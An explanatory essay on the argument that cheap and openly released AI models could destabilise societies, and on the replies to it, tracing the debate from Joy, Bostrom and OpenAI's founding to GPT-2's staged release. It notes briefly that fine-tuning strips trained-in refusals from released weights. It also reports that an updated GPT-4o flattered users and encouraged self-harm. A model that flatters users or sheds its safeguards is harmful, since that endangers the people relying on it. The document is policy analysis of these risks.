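# Cheap and openly released AI: the argument that it destabilises societies, and the replies

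## What open weights are and how cheap AI might destabilise a society

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. As of late 2026, the strongest of these models come mostly from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Whether developers should give powerful models away is now a major dispute in AI policy. Critics of open release argue that as AI becomes cheaper to copy and run, it reaches more people who will do damage with it, and that the damage could eventually exceed what a society can handle. Defenders reply that open models help the people who guard against attacks, that they reduce a few companies' control over the technology, and that withholding them achieves little because someone else will release something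 similar. Much of the dispute depends on what a model physically is and which costs fall when someone releases one.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Developers build a network of simple connected units, feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and let an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. (The term "parameters" covers the weights and a few other learned numbers.) The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than a hundred experts. The result is a file that contains what the model learned, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

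The developer of a closed model keeps the file. A user sends a request through an app, the developer's computers run the model, and the user receives only the answer. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the file on a public site such as Hugging Face. People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most publicly released models do not meet this definition. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models without their training code and under a restrictive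 licence.

The distinction matters less to the question of danger than the disputes over labels suggest, because someone who wants to misuse a model can do so with the weights alone. The training recipe matters more to researchers who want to know how the model came to behave as it does, and to anyone who hopes to train the next one.

### Why nobody can take a release back

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do about abuse: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate, cut off an account, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. These measures depend on requests passing through machines the developer controls, so none of them work on a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded.

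*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and urged people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's disks. People download that model more than three million times a month.

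Open release also weakens safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The filters that scan requests and answers are separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. The developer can't block that person by banning their account, because running the model doesn't require one. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of the released weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

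Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can recall the file. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones pass copies among themselves. Some developers make deletion pointless from the start. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes this release in its 2024 report on open weights, but it also observes that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. Legal pressure has some effect there, and the people who run the largest models are easier to find than someone with a small model on a laptop.

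Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which itself releases open weights. Because release is irreversible, waiting has value even when nobody knows whether a particular model is dangerous, though researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime.

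### Three costs that "cheap" runs together

Creating a capability for the first time is expensive because nobody yet knows the method and many experiments fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Reproducing the capability costs less than developing it first. The next developer knows that it can be done and often roughly how, and can buy better chips and use better algorithms. Some also use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of the first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner stresses that the price of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the price of matching any fixed level of performance drops steeply once somebody has reached it. How steeply it drops became a public question with DeepSeek's releases in 2025. An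 attacker needs only a model good enough for the job, such as breaking into a power grid, and after a few years that model may be far from the best.

Running the model also requires paying for chips, electricity, and the skill to set it all up, and larger models cost more to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes.

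An openly released model costs almost nothing to copy, since copying takes little more than bandwidth and a disk. Changing it is also cheap, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power and expertise than training from scratch. Running it still costs money. Users can reduce that cost by storing each weight with fewer digits, at some loss of quality, or by renting chips from a cloud company, but for the largest models it remains a real barrier. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the biggest open models is, for now, mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. They add that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people without those skills to download.

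Cheap closed services also spread capability. A swindler who wants a persuasive letter in good Portuguese can get one from a chatbot account without downloading any weights. Commoditisation, the process by which a capability becomes cheap and available from many suppliers, would therefore continue even if there were no open weights. Users can persuade closed models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and thieves could steal closed weights. The difference is that the provider of a closed service can still close the account of a user who gets past its safeguards.

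### When misuse becomes destabilisation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, and that use causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The break-in is the initial harm. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its secrets to a hostile state, lives lost later are the impact. Societies can intervene at each step from use onward. The threat of punishment deters some criminals, staff training and software stop some of the emails, and remedies limit the damage from the rest. Ordinary misuse is harm that a society can absorb with these defences, even if the victims are badly hurt.

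To destabilise a society is to cause more harm or disorder than its institutions can handle. A ransomware attack on one hospital, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, is a crime but does not meet that definition. Attacks on three hundred hospitals in a week would be destabilising in a country with only enough specialists to rescue twenty, even if no single attack were cleverer than before. One very large event, such as an engineered epidemic, could have the same effect, and so could a gradual increase in forged evidence that courts and election officials can no longer tell from real evidence.

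Tse and colleagues use the same comparison to decide when a developer should hold a model back. They say it should do so when the combined risk from the model's dangerous capabilities, the people who might exploit them and the settings in which the model will run outpaces what society can absorb. They treat this as a matter of judgement and offer no formula. On this view, the same model can be tolerable in one country and dangerous in another, or dangerous this year and tolerable in three years. A tally of misuse cases therefore cannot show that AI is destabilising a society without evidence of how its institutions coped.

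The argument against open weights is mainly about misuse. Cheap AI might also strain a society in other ways, above all by replacing workers, but a closed service can do that as readily as an open model. Tse and colleagues leave such systemic risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

### The argument in four premises

Writers put the case in different ways. With its parts separated, it runs like this:

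1. The cost of a given AI capability falls after its first appearance, and open release removes the cost of reproducing it, so more and more actors gain it.
2. Some of those actors intend harm or are careless.
3. Defence does not keep pace with what they can do.
4. Release cannot be undone.

Cheap AI, and especially the open release of powerful models, could therefore destabilise societies. This worry is older than the models themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a general form in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make mass destruction too easy for ordinary institutions to contain.

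The claim about bad actors depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack if they had the means. Among ten thousand people with the means, the chance that at least one would try is about 1 per cent, while among a hundred million, about a hundred would be expected to try. This calculation holds only if malice and competence are independent, which is doubtful. People who want to kill at random may lack the patience, materials or accomplices, and a model supplies none of these directly.

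The argument depends most on the claim about defence. Without it, the other premises imply only more crime and more policing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a reason to take the claim seriously in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, where they suggest that some fields may inherently favour the attacker. For example, even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Irreversibility does no direct harm, but it makes mistakes about the other premises more serious.

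People who argue over these premises use three measures. The first, marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, a new shop selling kitchen knives adds almost nothing to the danger of stabbings in a town that already has five. The NTIA's version of the test compares a release with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open weights already in circulation. But the NTIA also warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. A long series of releases can raise total risk considerably, even if each one seems harmless compared with the last.

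Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the other tools available. A cooking app helps a beginner a lot and a chef hardly at all, and the beginner's improvement should be measured against cooking with a cookbook rather than without instructions.

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more once both sides have it. Spray paint favours attackers, because the owner of a wall needs an afternoon to remove what someone with a cheap can painted in a minute. The balance can change as investment grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models in which growing investment by both sides favours attackers at low levels and defenders at high levels.

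The main replies deny different parts of the argument, and none of them denies that a release is permanent.

- Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, question premise 1, because research had not shown that open weights give attackers much beyond what closed models and web search already offer.
- A narrower objection to premise 1 is that the largest models still demand hardware and skill that few malicious people have.
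- The case for open defence rejects premise 3, on the ground that defenders who hold the weights can adapt a model and run it on their own systems without waiting for a supplier.
- The futility reply can grant all four premises and denies that one developer's restraint changes the outcome, since another will reach the same capability and publish it.
- The argument from concentrated power denies that withholding is the safer course, because control of AI by a few companies or governments is a danger in its own right.
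- In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* the objection is to the price of restriction: nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and there inspectors at least had enriched uranium to control.

Toner accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that societies are not ready for them, but she disagrees that governments must therefore keep such models out of circulation indefinitely. She argues that as the cost of a given capability falls, enforcement would have to reach ever smaller actors and would become more invasive and less effective. She would instead strengthen defences in the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and becoming widely available, and would accept modest delays to lengthen that time. She concedes that this may not be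 enough if AI advances very quickly.

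## 2000 to 2018: The fear of cheap destruction and the first case for openness

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, largely because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would have no such limit. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought individuals could misuse these technologies without large facilities or rare materials, because knowledge alone would be enough. The Register (2000) reported that self-replication worried him most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a germ or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

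The British astronomer Martin Rees put numbers on the same fear. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, and he bet a thousand dollars that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would have killed a million people. No terrorist attack killed anywhere near that many. Covid-19 killed millions, but scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory or from animals, so there is no agreement on whether he was right.

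Later writers on AI took from Joy and Rees the idea that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe can matter as much as the power of any one weapon.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which circulated in draft in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019, develops this idea by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Once people have drawn a ball, they can't put it back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

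Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of 1933, the year the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In this history, a bomb needs only a metal object, some glass and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. In the optimistic version, after the first few cities had burned, governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, nuclear civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb any more. Bostrom thinks it was luck that the real bomb turned out to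 be hard to make.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, though far less than that can destabilise a society. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would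 be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring about devastation.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have a strong incentive to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first would survive.
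- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people destroy civilisation by accident, as in a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter.

The fear about open weights is mainly a fear of Type 1, where greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He mentions AI mostly under Type 2a, as something that might tempt a state to strike first or a developer to launch a system before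 it is safe. A downloadable model would count as an "easy nuke" only if it removed whatever stops most people now. In computer crime that may be a lack of skill, and in biology it may be a lack of laboratory experience and materials.

### The arithmetic of many actors

The reasoning behind Type 1 is a short piece of probability. Suppose that each of N actors has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − q, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N. So the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in a million, it grows like this:

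| Actors (N) | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Nobody becomes more malicious between the first row and the last.

In a footnote, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to decisions to publish. When many people can each act alone, even a very unwise act becomes likely, because only one of them has to misjudge it. He calls this the "unilateralist's curse". If twenty well-meaning AI developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model was safe to release, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would release it would be 88 per cent. This version may bear on open weights more directly than the one about terrorists, since a single release is enough to make a model widely available.

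The formula is correct, but it assumes that q stays the same as N grows, and q probably falls. The first thousand people who master a dangerous technique tend to be specialists, and most of those who come later would fail if they tried. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, failed to cause mass deaths when it tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s. Suppose that each of a thousand specialists has a yearly chance of one in a million, and each of ten million newcomers has one in a billion. The total yearly risk is then about 1.1 per cent, whereas the simple formula gave near certainty. The newcomers still contribute ten times as much of that risk as the specialists do. An AI model that gave newcomers real skill would push the figure back up, which is why much of the later dispute is about uplift.

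Attempts are also correlated. Suppose ten million people download the same instructions, which have a one in ten chance of working. If they don't work, they fail for everyone, so the chance of any catastrophe can't exceed 10 per cent, however many people try. But if each person's overall chance of success is still one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is still ten, and about a hundred will follow if the instructions do work. Correlation makes disaster less likely but larger, which is a problem for institutions that can handle only a few emergencies at a time.

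Defences adapt as well. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, and police, vaccine makers and laboratory suppliers halve it every year, the risks of all future years add up to about 2 per cent. If it stays at 1 per cent, a catastrophe is almost certain in the long run. But defenders need something to learn from, such as failed attempts or small attacks, and they may not get it if a weapon kills a billion people the first time it works.

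The calculation shows that a very small q offers little reassurance when N is enormous and nobody has measured how q changes, though it doesn't show that spreading a capability to millions of people makes catastrophe certain.

### Remedies that are dangers in themselves

Bostrom doubts that milder remedies would be enough. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. He estimates that halving the number of such people, the apocalyptic residual, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. Devastation might take one willing person or many thousands. If that uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving the residual, a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, would affect the outcome in a small share of cases.

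Joy's remedy is little better in its general form, because stopping all dangerous invention would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom does favour avoiding particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which would make bombs easier to build. He also proposes "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Toner's proposal to strengthen defences before a capability spreads applies much the same principle to AI.

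None of this would stabilise a world in which the easy method is already public. He argues that states would then need preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Policing within states wouldn't be enough, because a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger every other country. Some form of global governance would have to compel it. The surveillance system might also have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary, because it would take years to build and someone could publish the method at any time.

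Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection that such a system could be catastrophic under the wrong government. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave unpopular minorities nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He offers one reason in favour of these powers and leaves open whether they would be good overall. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The argument from liberty is still made today. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and real terrorists when the US National Security Agency built its mass surveillance, and that in hindsight the loss of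 freedom still wasn't worth it.

The many-actors formula also applies to the proposed remedy, surveillance. If a surveillance state has a 1 per cent chance each year of coming under a tyrant's control, the chance that this happens within a century is 63 per cent. Anyone who accepts the first calculation should also count this risk when judging the remedy.

With AI, it is easier to control the few developers who can build a powerful model, and to keep that model from ever being released, than to watch everybody. This is a large part of the appeal of withholding weights, but the approach works only while few developers can build such models.

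### OpenAI's founding and Scott Alexander's reply

Bostrom treats each additional actor as a possible source of disaster, whereas OpenAI's founders saw additional actors mainly as protection. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence later released through litigation and OpenAI's own posts. Altman then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

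That December the two men became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents. The wording seems to have changed early on. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In that copy the phrase ends "as is possible safely".

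The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were one vastly superior AI and it went wrong, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, and it holds if many well-meaning people with good tools can stop a few attackers with the same tools. In the world of easy nukes they can't, because having a bomb doesn't protect people from someone else's.

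Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which begins with a parable set in the 1920s. Some people worry so much about one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent a version anyone can build from Model T Ford parts, and they send the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong will blow up half the planet, and someone makes that mistake within a week.

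Alexander worried more about a careless developer than about Dr. Evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good's best hope is that the most able researchers join her and give her a head start. If she publishes her work as she goes, he downloads it and switches it on while she is still testing, so the most careless person decides how soon the AI is used.

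The argument assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal level to far beyond human level in perhaps a month, too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. It also assumes that powerful AI is hard to control, so that carelessly built AI is dangerous. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's strategy makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, but he thought the harms it guarded against were far less serious than extinction. Governments break up monopolies, he wrote, and free software competes with Microsoft. Writers from 2023 onwards have treated concentrated control of AI as a much graver danger than he did.

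Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had petitioned for openness, questioned whether Dr. Amoral lacks only the plans. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) expected the first human-level AI to need enormous computing resources, which few careless individuals have. He has been right about the cost of training. Progress since 2015 has also come through a series of models from competing companies, which fits a hard takeoff poorly but doesn't rule one out later. In 2015, though, openness mostly meant releasing papers and code. The cost of training is a weaker barrier to misuse when developers release weights, because anyone who downloads a finished model avoids that cost.

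Alexander's post reached OpenAI's leaders within weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a court document in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sends Musk the link on 2 January 2016 and calls open-sourcing AI "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, read the post and replied that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give away its most advanced technology. The exchange also shows that, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's leaders already regarded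 its openness as temporary.

### How openness shrinks the margin for safety

Krakovna observed in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and many of them feared that a small group would decide the future alone. Bostrom gave the most careful treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he takes openness to mean prompt release of source code and free publication of algorithms and ideas. He expects openness to do good in the short run, because more people can use existing techniques at little cost. His worries are about the final stage before superintelligent AI.

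If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still come first, but one with a two-month lead will be overtaken. The same applies to safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can use the safe one and keep its lead. A larger group of near-equal developers is also more likely to include one careless enough to skip the safety work, just as a larger group of actors is more likely to include a malicious one.

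Competitors narrow the leading lab's advantage even if they publish nothing. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous just by becoming a credible competitor, and then made matters worse by publishing results that might help less careful groups catch up.

Bostrom also gives several reasons for openness. It makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety, since it is easier for a team to fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. If developers expect to share in the benefits whoever wins the race, they have less reason to rush. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now may also favour openness because it brings the benefits sooner, and almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year. But Bostrom is sceptical of Altman's hope that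 many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that they would side with humans.

He concludes that openness about science and code would take away a leading developer's ability to slow down, which is a strong reason against it if the aim is to reduce the risk of extinction. He would still share safety techniques, and sees a case for openness about an organisation's goals and plans. He also considers a compromise in which a developer stays open while AI is weak and closes later, a plan Sutskever had described in private a year earlier. But a promise of openness that the developer can withdraw does not reassure people who fear a monopoly.

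How far the racing argument applies to open weights depends on what developers release. The leader's closest rivals would learn little from a model a year behind the frontier, so releasing it would hardly narrow the gap between them, though it may still help criminals. Publishing the world's best model and the method behind it would be close to the case Bostrom feared.

### Cheaper attacks, and when defence catches up

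Alexander and Bostrom mostly discussed machines that didn't exist. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dealt with crimes that were already familiar or soon would be, and predicted three changes.

Existing threats would expand, because AI can do work that used to take human labour and expertise. A swindler used to have to choose between sending one crude email to a million people and spending a week researching a single victim, but software that does the research and writing makes it possible to target many people individually. New threats would come from tasks that had been impractical for humans; one of the report's examples was imitating a particular person's voice with synthetic speech. Typical attacks would also change, becoming more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and exploiting weaknesses in AI systems. In the formula, cheap labour raises both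 the number of actors and the number of attempts each can make. The report urged researchers to consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on, and to warn the people affected when they could foresee harm.

These arguments describe what attackers gain, but defenders can buy cheaper labour too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how much both sides have already invested. AI that scales up existing abilities might have an effect similar to a rise in investment.

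In the cyberattack case, attacker and defender both search a program for flaws, and the defender repairs those it finds. To get in, the attacker must find at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the program has ten flaws and each side has the same independent chance p of finding each one, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10. When p is 1 per cent, each side will probably find nothing, and the attacker succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the attacker typically finds several flaws, the defender misses some of them, and the success rate is 94 per cent. At 99 per cent, the defender repairs almost everything, and the success rate falls back to about 10 per cent.

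On this model, Altman and his critics could both be right, at different times. Giving everyone better tools makes things worse before the peak and better after it, so much depends on where a society is on the curve when a tool arrives and whether defenders can get it first. The calculation also assumes that both sides search equally hard, that the supply of flaws is fixed, and that a repair takes effect everywhere at once. But a hospital running ten-year-old software gains nothing from a repair its supplier made last week. In biology the improvement may never come, because finding a weakness in the human body doesn't give anyone a way to repair it in eight billion people.

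## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2 is held back, Stable Diffusion is not

In February 2019 OpenAI described a new model, GPT-2, in a paper but released only its smallest version, because it thought the full model too risky to publish. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word on text from about eight million web pages, and it could continue an invented headline with several plausible paragraphs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the misuses OpenAI had in mind, including producing fake product reviews, fake comments on news articles and fake news in bulk.

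### Nine months of staged release

Over the rest of the year OpenAI published larger and larger versions, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it staggered the releases to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
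| February | 124 million | The paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the large models' output and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers cooperated with OpenAI's approach. The start-up Hugging Face held back its large model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back Grover, a fake-news generator they had built to study how to detect machine-written fake news. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. As Bostrom's unilateralist's curse predicts, however, one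 dissenting pair was enough to make a copy public. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs in August to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that holding back the original was therefore futile.

OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and anarchism.

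OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to reach at least 99.9 per cent. Suppose a newspaper receives a million comments and machines wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine comments would catch 9,500 of the fakes, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 comments written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag 990.

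When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI couldn't monitor copies running on other people's machines and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth using for crime. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

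OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation. This argument from marginal risk is weak because OpenAI had itself released the comparison version three months earlier.

Opinions of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 varied. Gokaslan objected to the length of the delay, since people who find flaws in software often wait only about a month before publishing them. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a larger one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to give researchers access. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's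 policy director, defended the decision as practice. He argued that if the field would one day have to handle much more dangerous research, somebody had to create examples for it to learn from.

Clark's defence is stronger than any claim that the delay protected the public. Other laboratories copied the practice, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey from Stanford, proposed improving it by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing theirs.

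### When publishing helps the defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy never protects anyone for long and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, asked whether the comparison with computer security was sound. Their framework covers only whether publishing a piece of research causes more misuse than it prevents, and leaves out the economic and scientific benefits, which could justify publication even when it increases misuse.

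Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from one another. A state with its own AI researchers may gain little from a published model, but they warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, since many others lack both the talent and the computing power. They deliberately exclude the possibility that another laboratory might publish the same thing a month later, and tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good question for people writing a rule for everyone, but it is less useful to a single developer whose competitors have already decided to publish, which was close to OpenAI's position by November 2019.

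Attackers must also be able to use what they read. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight is most useful to near-experts, while code helps people with less skill. Trained weights particularly help people who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

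The same two tests apply to defenders. A warning helps them little if they already know about the threat, and a large platform such as Facebook employs researchers who would probably have made the discovery themselves. Publication does more good if it brings many new people to work on the problem. It can also help attackers, who can use a published detector to practise evading it. When the Grover team removed every article its detector recognised, the detector did worse on those that remained.

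This effort achieves little unless a fix exists and people adopt it. Software is unusually likely to meet both conditions, compared with Shevlane and Dafoe's other cases.

| Weakness | Fix | What it takes to spread the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks, that removes the flaw completely | An automatic update |
| Master-key systems, where one tenant's key reveals the key to the whole building (published in 2003) | New locks without a master key | A locksmith's visit to every building |
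| A newly designed virus | A vaccine, if one is possible; there is still none for HIV | Vaccinating a population |
| Trust in a familiar voice on the telephone | Software that recognises synthetic speech, or a change of habits | Monitoring private calls, or persuading everyone to stop trusting voices |

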